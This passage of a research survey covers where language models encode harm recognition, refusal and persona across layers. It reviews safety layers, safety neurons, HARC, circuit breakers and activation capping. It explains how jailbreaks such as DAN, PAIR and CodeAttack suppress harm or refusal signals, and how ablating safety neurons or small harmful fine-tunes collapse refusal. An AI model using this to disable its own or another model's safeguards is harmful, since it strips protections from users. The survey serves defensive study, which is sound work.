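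The jump shows when the model words its refusal, which may be well after it decides to refuse. While a model is still reasoning, it isn't about to start a reply with "Sorry" or "Sure", so the score would miss a decision expressed as "this request is dangerous". Reblitz-Richardson found that in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the reasoning text could lead the model to refuse or keep it from refusing. This suggests that the reasoning plays a part in the decision.

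### Does the score favour late layers?

A similar objection applies to depth. As in the Dallas example, the logit lens can miss a concept until it becomes a word. If a middle layer determines that the model will refuse and later layers turn that into "Sorry", the writing score will attribute the refusal to the later layers. Weng and colleagues tried three other word lists on three models and still found that the writing happened in late layers, but this doesn't answer the objection because every list consisted of words from the start of replies.

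Their patching experiments answer this better because they measure the model's final output, where the logit lens is exact. The researchers ran a harmless prompt but copied in the attention updates from the paired harmful prompt at a few layers. They then repeated this run with the MLP updates at some later layers reset to their original values. If attention affects refusal through those MLPs, resetting them should remove the effect. The table shows the results with reasoning switched off, including refusal counts for no edit, copied attention, and copied attention with reset MLPs. Layers are numbered from 0.

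| Model (layers) | Attention copied at | MLPs reset at | Harmless requests refused, out of 100 | Share of output shift removed | Same, for randomly chosen later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 11–13 | 14–18 | 11 → 24 → 14 | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 18–21 | 21–23 | 11 → 39 → 14 | 65% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B (48) | 25–28 | 32–35 | 14 → 58 → 16 | 82% | 74% |

In these three models, later MLPs account for much of the effect. In a separate test, resetting attention at the same layers removed only 19% of the shift in Gemma and made it larger in the other two. But the pathway isn't universal. In Qwen3.5-9B, resetting the MLPs removed only 19% of the shift, and copying attention didn't change the number of refusals. The edits also had little effect on behaviour in models that had reasoned first.

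The experiments don't support the more specific claim that the last quarter of the network writes the refusal. Weng and colleagues reset the earliest sustained run of MLPs that write refusal after recognition, so the reset MLPs lie between 0.44 and 0.73 of depth. In Qwen3-8B, the randomly chosen MLPs were almost at the end, at layers 32, 33 and 35, and resetting them removed less than half as much as resetting those at layers 21–23. However, an earlier reset also changes the input to every later layer, so this comparison doesn't show that the late MLPs are unimportant.

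The best evidence on how a model writes a refusal comes from a different model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Every layer except the first has a set of smaller "expert" networks instead of a single MLP. Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each update affects the final refusal words, including its effects through later layers. Almost all of the net effect came from layer 18, where the experts promoted refusal (+9.5) and attention opposed it (−8.9). Halving that layer's attention update turned 54% of harmful answers into refusals with little loss of fluency.

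Steering Sarvam-30B with a harmfulness direction worked at much earlier layers. When applied at every generated token, it turned 80–93% of harmful answers into refusals at layers 5, 8 and 10, but only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. So the last layer affects refusal, and harmfulness has to enter several layers before it.

Skipping layers gives further evidence that recognising harm isn't enough to produce a refusal. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found that harmful intent was already detectable in intermediate layers, but that running or skipping a single later layer could still change whether the response was safe. FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) that saves computation by skipping some of layers 17–32, gave harmful responses to 42% of one set of jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the full model. Restoring one skipped layer made the model safer or less safe,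 depending on the layer. Refusal therefore depends on which later layers run as well as on how many.

### The 2024 account: recognition, emotion, refusal

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier account similar to Weng and colleagues', but with three stages instead of two. It trained simple classifiers on the last token at every layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In both base and chat models, accuracy was near chance at the embeddings and passed 95% within the first few layers. In Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers, the logit lens showed words with negative emotion for harmful requests and positive words for harmless ones around layers 16–24. Later layers turned these into the opening words of a refusal or an answer. The base model lacked the middle step and favoured formatting words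 such as "answer" for both kinds of request.

The finding about base models has held up well. The claim that recognition takes only a few layers has weaker support. Zhou and colleagues took the harmful questions from attack benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the normal ones, so a classifier could have learned differences in topic and style instead of harm. Weng and colleagues used matched prompts, and the attention layers they selected as best for recognition were 11–13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 38–39 of 40 in Qwen3-14B.

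Zhou and colleagues also proposed that jailbreaks leave early recognition of harm intact but disrupt its link to negative emotion. Their early-layer classifiers distinguished jailbreaks from both plain harmful requests and normal ones almost perfectly, but the unusual format of jailbreaks may be enough to explain this. To assess the link, they measured how consistently a model's middle layers favoured the same few words across harmful requests. Across seven models, higher consistency was associated with fewer successful jailbreaks (a correlation of −0.81).

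In a causal test, replacing the last token's activation at layer 23 with one from a question about editing photos moved the model towards agreeing to help. But the copied activation carried everything the model had computed about the photo question, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of emotion. A middle step between recognising harm and writing a refusal remains plausible. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLPs that carried attention's effect were at layers 14–18, well before the output layer.

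### HARC: training harm and refusal to activate together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the harmfulness and refusal directions are at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine similarity peaks near layer 12 of 32 and is lowest in layers 20–28. For the same model, Siu and colleagues' search picked a refusal direction from layer 10, close to the depth where refusal is hardest to distinguish from harmfulness. This supports Arditi and colleagues' caution that their refusal direction might represent harm.

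Both directions come from the same comparison of harmful with harmless prompts and differ only in token position, so position alone might explain the divergence. Chua and colleagues therefore computed two more directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. They defined harmfulness as the difference between harmful and harmless replies, and refusal as the difference between refusals and harmful replies. At layer 27, each direction from the replies aligned with its counterpart from the prompts and was nearly orthogonal to the directions for the other concept. At layer 12, all four were entangled. In Sarvam-30B, by contrast, Kompella and Mahajan found the two concepts nearly orthogonal at every layer. They defined refusal by comparing refused with answered requests, which probably mixes less harmfulness into the refusal direction.

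Successful jailbreaks affected the two prompt directions in different ways at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | Method | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona without rules | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Has another model reword the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The result for DAN matches Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The result for PAIR conflicts with Weng and colleagues' finding that PAIR left harm recognition partly intact and weakened the model's ability to write a refusal. The two studies used different measures at different layers, and neither explains the disagreement. Once the model began writing its harmful reply, both signals returned strongly for DAN and PAIR,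 but too late to stop the reply. A monitor that also reads the reply could therefore catch attacks whose prompts hide the harm.

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, fine-tunes a model so that both signals rise together. For a harmful prompt, the main penalty at each selected layer is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the last instruction token's activation and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the same measure for the last template token and the refusal direction, and m is a target. The penalty is zero once both similarities reach m. For harmless prompts, any positive similarity adds to the penalty. The same rules apply to the reply. Further terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its predictions on harmless requests close to those of the original model. Chua and colleagues chose layers where harmfulness and refusal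 were well separated but each was consistent between prompt and reply. These were layers 25–28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21–24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. It shows the average success rate of four jailbreaks and how often the model refused harmless requests from XSTest, which are worded to look harmful.

| Model | Measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
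|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks that succeed | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks that succeed | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

HARC was better on both measures, and average scores on general ability hardly changed. The comparison doesn't prove that coupling the directions caused the improvement, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves behaviour on harmless requests. That term may explain much of the difference in unnecessary refusals.

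CodeAttack was the exception, as its success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. Its prompts barely activate either direction, and Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can strengthen an existing signal but not create one. An attacker who can fine-tune the model can also undo HARC with only about 160 harmful examples.

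## Safety layers: protecting part of the network during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it to. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and its score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0% to 41%. If refusal depended on a few layers, a developer could freeze those and train the rest. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) claims that such layers exist as a contiguous block in the middle of the model, and that this block is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones.

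### Finding and freezing the block

Li, Yao and colleagues first computed the cosine similarity between the last-token activations of two prompts at each layer. They did this for pairs of normal requests and for pairs of one normal and one malicious request. In four instruct models, the two similarity curves coincide in the first layers, separate quickly over a middle range and then level off. The range where they separate gives a first estimate of the block of safety layers.

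To find the block's edges, the researchers used over-rejection, the tendency of instruct models to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?" They multiplied all the parameters in the estimated block by a constant and counted how many of 731 such requests the model refused, then repeated this after extending the block by one layer. If the constant is above 1, adding a layer that matters for safety should raise the count, while adding an irrelevant layer should dilute the effect and lower the count, so the edge is where the count peaks. If the constant is below 1, the edge is where the count is lowest.

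In slides summarising the paper, Baek lists the resulting blocks.

| Model (total layers) | Safety layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32) | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (32) | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Gemma-2B-it (18) | 6–11 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Phi-3-mini (32) | 11–15 | 0.34–0.47 |

The two Llama blocks begin less than a fifth of the way through the network, so "middle" describes them only loosely. In the first three models, the source layer of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is at or just below the top of the block, so two unrelated methods point to similar depths.

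The last step is Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which sets the block's gradients to zero during later fine-tuning, so that only the other layers change. Li, Yao and colleagues report that models trained this way give far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned models and perform similarly on the new task.

### Why base models show no gap

Li, Yao and colleagues also plotted the similarity curves for the base versions of three of the models (Microsoft hasn't released one for Phi-3). The gap was missing from these curves, so they concluded that safety training creates the safety layers. A similarity gap and a trained probe measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that probes can detect harm in base models.

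Some made-up activations show how both results can hold. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part common to all prompts, with length 10, a part specific to the prompt's topic, with length 5, and, for malicious prompts only, a harm component of length s. If all these parts are at right angles to each other, the similarities are

normal–normal: 100 / 125 = 0.80

normal–malicious: 100 / √(125 × (125 + s²))

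When s increases from 1 to 8, the second value falls from 0.797 to 0.65, and the difference in the average angle between prompts grows from 0.3 to 12.5 degrees. A linear probe that reads the harm component separates the prompts perfectly in both cases. Base models may therefore contain a small but readable harm component that post-training enlarges. This would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that post-training doesn't systematically improve harm probes.

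*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found the same widening gap in instruct models, but inferred that the lower layers can't identify malicious content. The curves don't support that inference, because a layer can hold the information without showing a gap. An informal blog post, *spending days on geometric safety mapping the activation 1*, gives a small example from the base model Pythia-1.4B (24 layers), where safe and harmful prompts hardly differed in angle before the final layer but did differ in magnitude and variance.

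The similarity gap may instead reflect a coming refusal. It was measured at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations reflect a coming refusal more than harm. This would explain why the gap is absent from models that haven't been trained to refuse. Plotting the same curves at the last token of the instruction would help separate the two explanations.

### Do the edges and the protection hold up?

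The gap itself is easy to reproduce. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with nine new sets of harmful questions and found the same three phases at nearly the same layers in all four models.

The scaling test did much worse. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so Li, Su and colleagues used keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge that agreed closely with a human rater. Neither method reproduced the number of refusals reported for the unmodified Llama-2. They then ran the test on the original 731 requests and on two new sets of the same size. Llama-2's curves had several peaks, so its upper edge could be layer 16, 20, 24 or 29. Llama-3's could be layer 13, 16 or 28. Gemma's curve on the original requests was too smooth to identify an edge, and Phi-3's curves on the new sets had no usable minimum.

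Several peaks are hard to explain if the only safety-relevant layers form one block and all others just dilute its effect. The simpler explanation in *SLDR* (2026) is that strengthening some layers increases refusal and strengthening others decreases it. The count could then rise and fall repeatedly as the block grows.

Freezing roughly the right layers might help preserve safety even if the safety layers have no sharp boundaries. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) tested this by freezing different parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat while training it to accept images.

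| Frozen layers | Text-only attacks that succeed | Accuracy on multimodal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 48.3% |

Only freezing the claimed safety layers gave any protection, and even then two in five attacks succeeded. Freezing the 17 layers above them didn't help, so the number of frozen layers can't explain the protection.

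Which layers are worth freezing seems to depend on the fine-tuning data. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained the same model on ten examples designed to replace its identity with an obedient one. The jailbreak rate afterwards was 99.80% with no layers frozen, 79.61% with the bottom three frozen and 1.15% with the bottom six frozen. Those six layers are all below the claimed block, and freezing them in the image experiment had made the model slightly less safe.

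The most demanding test is *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), which fine-tuned models directly on harmful requests and answers and compared SPPFT with freezing an equally wide control block elsewhere. In Gemma-2B-it, the refusal rate after the attack was 1–9% with nothing frozen, 12–19% with the safety layers frozen and 4–15% with the control block frozen. The control did better than SPPFT in one of three runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the safety layers did not restore refusal, but it reduced the rate of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful, while freezing the control block did not. The unfrozen layers also changed more, on average, than they did when nothing was frozen, so the training partly compensated for the frozen block.

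### Safety neurons in the first layers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues looked for much smaller units. They define a neuron as one row or column of a parameter matrix, in either the attention or the MLP part of a layer. For a harmful request x, the importance of neuron N is

‖h without N (x) − h(x)‖

where h is the activation after the neuron's layer and "without N" means with that neuron's parameters set to zero. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its importance passes a threshold on every harmful request in the set.

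Switching off these neurons, about 0.5% of the total, raised the average attack success rate in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 4.2% to 87.2%. Average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the rise. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised the attack success rate only to 6.0%. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

To locate the effect, the researchers switched off safety neurons layer by layer, starting from the bottom. Refusal had almost entirely collapsed once the safety neurons were off in the first 10 of 32 layers in Llama-2 and Mistral, and in the first 16 of 32 in Llama-3. When they started from the top, refusal collapsed only once nearly all the safety neurons were off. *SoK* (2025) likewise found that neuron edits affected safety most in early layers, somewhat less in middle layers and hardly at all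 in late ones.

The conflict with the safety-layers claim is partly a matter of wording, because the "first layers" and "middle layers" overlap. Llama-3's whole safety block, layers 6–12, lies within its first 16 layers, and Llama-2's block begins within its first 10. The counts are cumulative, so they can't show how much the lowest six layers contribute by themselves. The top-down result is harder to reconcile with a self-contained middle block, because it suggests that neurons near the bottom can sustain refusal after most of those above them are turned off.

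Which neurons are identified as safety neurons also depends partly on the prompts used to find them. Li, Su and colleagues ran the search on ten sets of harmful requests and divided the number of neurons found with all ten by the number found with at least one. The result was 0.48–0.62 across four models. This is a strict measure, since a neuron missing from one set counts against it. But the overlap fell to 0.14–0.19 after the team removed neurons that also mattered for harmless requests. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which used a different search, also found that safety and helpfulness neurons largely coincide. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared five languages and found that the safety neurons for any two typically overlapped by less than 30%.

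Training only these neurons on 50 examples of refusals cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 65.5% to 2.0%. Preserving safety during later training was harder. When Llama-2-7B-Chat received this safety training before the GSM8K training, its harmfulness score still reached 38%, compared with 41% without it. Restricting the safety training to neurons that the model doesn't rely on for ordinary text lowered the score to 26%. The researchers say there were too few such neurons to reach zero.

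### Editing layers and breaking circuits

Other defences change chosen layers instead of freezing them. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024), Zhao, Li and colleagues used 200 harmful prompts to find the layers most critical for safety, several of which were early. They separately used 500 jailbreak prompts to choose target layers, whose activations could be decoded into a safe response. They then trained the critical layers to make that response more likely when the target layers' activations are decoded.

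*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) aims to disrupt harmful generation itself. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, it trains small added matrices in layers 0–20 but computes its objective from the activations at layers 10 and 20 of 32 (relative depths 0.31 and 0.63). The penalties at those layers are

harmful text: max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

ordinary text: ‖h_old − h_new‖

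where h_old comes from the original model and h_new from the one in training. The first penalty reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one, so the model can no longer continue harmful text in the usual way. The second keeps ordinary behaviour intact. When the researchers began the model's reply with instructions for making a bomb, the activations moved away from their old directions and often became much longer.

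Zhao, Zhang and colleagues later compared circuit breakers with their own method on four kinds of attack. Circuit breakers cut the attacks' average success rate from 65.5% to 3.0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 100% to 92.5% on the base model. One likely reason is that circuit breakers preserve a model's existing refusals without teaching new ones, and a base model has few to preserve. The comparison also scored replies by keywords, so it may have missed some cases where circuit breakers disrupted harmful text without producing a refusal.

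### A mechanism or a measurement?

"Safety layers" are best understood as the layers of an instruct model where the activations for malicious and normal prompts separate fastest. The freezing experiment on Llama-2 is decent evidence that these layers also have some causal role. The evidence that they are a distinct mechanism with fixed boundaries is weak, mainly because the boundaries moved when the test requests changed.

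Different measurements also pick out different layers. *Surgery* (2026) lists seven methods for finding safety-critical layers, based on gradients, probes, perturbed weights, disabled neurons or prompt similarity. Some of these methods roughly agree. A probe scan in *UpSafe°C* (2025) found safety signals concentrated in a few intermediate layers, and the layers it selected barely changed between datasets. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) found several sensitive layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with features for different kinds of harm at different layers.

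A geometric measure can also be a poor guide to what a layer does. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) showed that cosine similarity poorly predicts how much performance drops when a layer is removed. The paper studied general performance, so it doesn't directly test safety layers, but its result is a reason to prefer evidence from interventions over geometric measures.

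The interventions suggest that freezing the block gives limited protection because fine-tuning does much of its damage to the processing that follows after the model detects harm. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) fine-tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and then probed every layer. A probe for harmful requests still reached 0.98 accuracy, but a probe for the decision to refuse did no better than always guessing the more common answer. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers after harmless fine-tuning, but a signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. Copying activations between the original and fine-tuned models showed that the main cause of the change was the final layer, which is far later than any block SPPFT would freeze.

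## Persona: where a model's character becomes a stable direction

A model's persona is the character it plays. Chat models play a helpful assistant by default and can take on other characters when a prompt asks for one. Persona affects the whole reply, so researchers usually measure it by averaging activations over every token of the reply. Refusal usually shows in the reply's first words, and refusal studies mostly read activations from a token or two just before the reply begins.

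### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for single traits such as malice or sycophancy. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. It uses five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it not to. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, giving 200 replies. The persona vector at a layer is the difference of means between the two sets of replies.

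Chen and colleagues chose the layer by steering at different depths and comparing how strongly the replies showed the trait. They tried every fourth layer, so the best layer could be up to three layers away from the one they reported. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers), they recommended layer 20 (relative depth 0.71) for most traits and layer 16 (0.57) for hallucination. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers), they recommended layer 16 (0.50). *PERSONA* (2026) ran a separate search on the same Qwen model, using vectors for the high and low ends of five personality traits. Of layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, layer 20 was best on average and for eight of the ten vectors. The test used the same strength at every layer, so another layer might do better at a different strength.

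These searches use another language model to score how strongly each reply expresses the trait, and those scores can be misleading. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 while it played economic games. Adding an altruism vector raised the average gift out of a $100 endowment from $15 to as much as $55. But in several games, a forgiveness vector made the model's replies sound more forgiving while its choices became less forgiving. A layer search that scores only wording could therefore find the layer that best controls how a model talks about a trait rather than how it acts. Subtracting the altruism vector had weaker effects, and strong subtraction raised offers in two games, so subtracting a persona vector doesn't necessarily produce the opposite trait.

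Traits become readable at an earlier layer than the one best for steering. *DPN-LE* (2026) plotted MLP activations for replies at opposite ends of five personality traits. The two groups first separated at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and moved further apart in later layers. Such plots show only the few directions with the most variation, so a probe might separate the groups at an earlier layer. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found that neurons responding to personality prompts were most concentrated in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

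### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a reviewer, a pirate and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts per role. A judge model removed replies that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from the rest into one vector per role.

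They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as consultant and evaluator. The model's default assistant lay almost at the end of this direction but somewhere in the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis at each layer as

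v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average over the fully played roles)

The cosine similarity between this axis and the main direction of role variation was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer, which the team used for most measurements. So the contrast between the assistant and other characters is a major part of how roles differ throughout the network. These figures compare two directions at the same layer, so they don't show that the axis keeps the same direction across layers. The two directions also may not match in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the default assistant didn't lie at one end of the main direction, so Lu and colleagues recommend computing the contrast directly.

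Steering at a middle layer showed that the axis affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the assistant end of the axis and told it to act as a debugger, it stopped identifying itself as Qwen and claimed to be a software developer named Alex Carter. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. The model usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

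Much of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the instruct model's replies, its main directions of role variation were nearly identical to the instruct model's. Both models processed the same text, which may account for some of the similarity. Steering gives better evidence, because when the instruct model's axis was added to base models, their self-descriptions more often included supportive or professional roles, such as therapist or consultant.

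### Keeping a model in its default character

Lu and colleagues also tracked the models' positions on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code, and mostly did so when helping with writing. They moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. A reply's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. Distance from the assistant end was moderately correlated with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39–0.52).

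Coding may be more prone to drift than this suggests. *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in long agentic coding sessions across 23 frontier models from 10 organisations, although the amount varied. The sessions were much longer than Lu and colleagues' conversations, and the two studies measured drift differently, so both results could be right.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping:

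h → h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If τ is 5, an activation with a value of 3 moves up to 5 and one with a value of 7 doesn't change, whereas ordinary steering would shift both. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of values from role-playing and default replies, which is close to the assistant's average.

Capping a single layer had too little effect, so Lu and colleagues tested blocks of neighbouring layers at different depths. The best blocks were layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen (0.72–0.83) and 56–71 of 80 in Llama (0.70–0.89), well past the middle layer used for reading and steering. Capping these layers cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Those jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time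 across the three original models, so many would still succeed after a 60% cut. The team also used these evaluations to choose the layers, so the measured reduction may be slightly too high.

The cap doesn't transfer well between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed the axis in 31 languages at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English runs. Similarity rose through the middle layers, but languages with less text on the web were less similar to English at every depth. At the layers used for capping, the average default activation in each of the 30 other languages was below the English threshold, so an English cap would alter ordinary replies in those languages.

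### The attention layers that set the direction

Izawa and colleagues tested whether a persona vector keeps the same direction from layer to layer. They computed vectors for six traits, including malice, sycophancy and humour, at the input and output of every attention and MLP sublayer, then compared them. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually in early layers, then shifted sharply at a single attention update, in layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. It then stayed stable through the last layer.

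Before the shift, the persona vectors from neighbouring attention and MLP updates pointed in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled. After the shift, they were largely at right angles, which left the established direction mostly intact.

Izawa and colleagues then steered each attention and MLP update separately, before it joined the residual stream. Steering MLP updates did very little. Steering attention updates had a large effect only at layer 14 in Llama and mainly at layer 20 in Qwen, or layer 19 for hallucination. This is good evidence that the geometric shift matters for behaviour. In a later ablation in Qwen, the researchers chose attention heads from layers 20, 15 and 19, which had all shown substantial effects under steering. Removing the most influential heads from these layers sharply reduced the trait, while removing similar heads from layers 24 and 18 changed little.

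Three heads in the main layer contributed most to every trait in each model. Steering only these heads usually gave a better balance between trait strength and coherent text than steering the residual stream. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads could reach an average trait score of 60.7 out of 100 while keeping the text reasonably coherent, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. The heads were the best place to steer in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. Steering the residual stream right after attention worked better for making Llama more malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

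These results help explain Chen and colleagues' choice of layers. They chose layer 20 in Qwen, where the direction becomes stable, and layer 16 in Llama, two layers after it becomes stable. Steering at these layers adds a direction that later layers preserve. Hallucination in Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, because its recommended steering layer, 16, comes before the attention layer with the largest effect.

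In Gemma-3-12B, persona vectors changed direction sharply at several depths rather than just one. Both this model and Qwen3-30B-A3B had influential heads in several attention layers. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread the function over more layers, but these two models also differ in architecture from the smaller ones.

### Form in early layers, meaning later

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason why early persona directions differ from later ones. The paper examines user personas, meaning the model's impression of the person it is talking to, in Llama 2 13B chat (40 layers). It uses steering vectors built from yes-or-no questions about traits such as altruism and selfishness.

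The design separates a vector's meaning from the answer used to build it. Answering "Yes" to a question about altruism describes much the same person as answering "No" to one about selfishness, so the two vectors should be alike if a layer represents only meaning. Instead, vectors built from "Yes" resembled one another whatever trait they described. The pattern was visible at layer 5, stronger at layer 13 and slightly weaker in later layers.

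When the researchers compared only vectors built from "Yes", socially positive and negative traits were mixed at layer 5, began to separate at layer 13 and formed two distinct groups by layer 27. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that form shapes the vectors early and meaning shapes them from the middle layers on. The claim about meaning is well supported, but the influence of form doesn't disappear after the early layers, and was greater at layer 13 than at layer 5.

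They tested steering at every other layer from 5 to 39 and measured how much each user persona changed the model's tendency to refuse. The effect was strongest at layer 13 (0.33). They explain this with stages of processing much like those of Lad and colleagues. In their account, by layer 13 the model has mostly finished combining the input and has begun to represent its meaning, but hasn't yet started predicting the next word.

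A comparison of two other vectors, one for refusing and one for complying, fits this account. They were very similar up to layer 7, differed most at layer 15, and then grew more alike until about layer 27. Both sets of training questions used similar words and ended in "Yes", which would make the vectors similar while the model processes wording and again when it prepares its answer. The match in depth is suggestive, but no experiment tested whether the best steering layer moves when the timing of the stages changes.

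Persona vectors computed from replies may have a similar weakness: in early layers, they could partly represent vocabulary, because a humorous reply contains different words from a neutral one. This would fit Izawa and colleagues' finding that the direction changes in early layers, though they didn't test this explanation.

### How an early edit develops through later layers

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-3-4B-it (34 layers) into sparse-autoencoder features. They compared replies as the default assistant, replies in four assigned roles, and stories about invented characters. After filtering, they kept 108 features at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22, and steered with each one to see its effect.

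| Effect of the feature | Layer 9 (0.26) | Layer 17 (0.50) | Layer 22 (0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings out the assistant's identity or habits | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Changes the tone, for example to childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Introduces a subject, for example machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |

The general distinction between answering as the assistant and speaking as a character appears in early layers, while most features that give a character its particular voice appear in later ones. One feature at layer 9 was active in only 8% of assistant replies but in over 90% of replies for each assigned role. Adding it made the writing more literary and immersive, and subtracting it restored the assistant's manner.

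Danilov and colleagues also measured how such edits develop across later layers. At each layer, they computed their own difference-of-means axis from the assistant to the four roles, rather than using the axis Lu and colleagues published. They added or subtracted a feature at one layer and measured movement along the axis at every later layer. They removed the movement that random features with the same alignment to the axis would produce.

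For five of six narrative features steered at layer 9, the effect generally grew until layer 20 (0.59), shrank, and then rose again towards the end. The sixth shifted the model in the wrong direction until layer 21, then steadily in the expected direction. Features steered at layer 17 mostly kept a stable effect, and those steered at layer 22 had a weak effect.

This uneven path shows that later layers keep processing an edit after it enters the residual stream. The researchers measured each effect relative to the spread among random features, which also changes with depth, so the dip could reflect a wider spread instead of less movement towards the role. The result is still a reason not to judge an early edit by its effect a few layers later.

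### What persona shares with refusal

Adding a difference-of-means direction to the residual stream can control both persona and refusal, and the best layer for each depends on the model. Two models appear in both the persona and the refusal studies. The refusal layers below come from Siu and colleagues' searches.

| Measurement | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona direction settles | 14 (0.44) | 20 (0.71) |
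| Recommended layer for most persona vectors | 16 (0.50) | 20 (0.71) |
| Refusal direction, ordinary steering | 10–11 (0.31–0.34) | 15 (0.54) |
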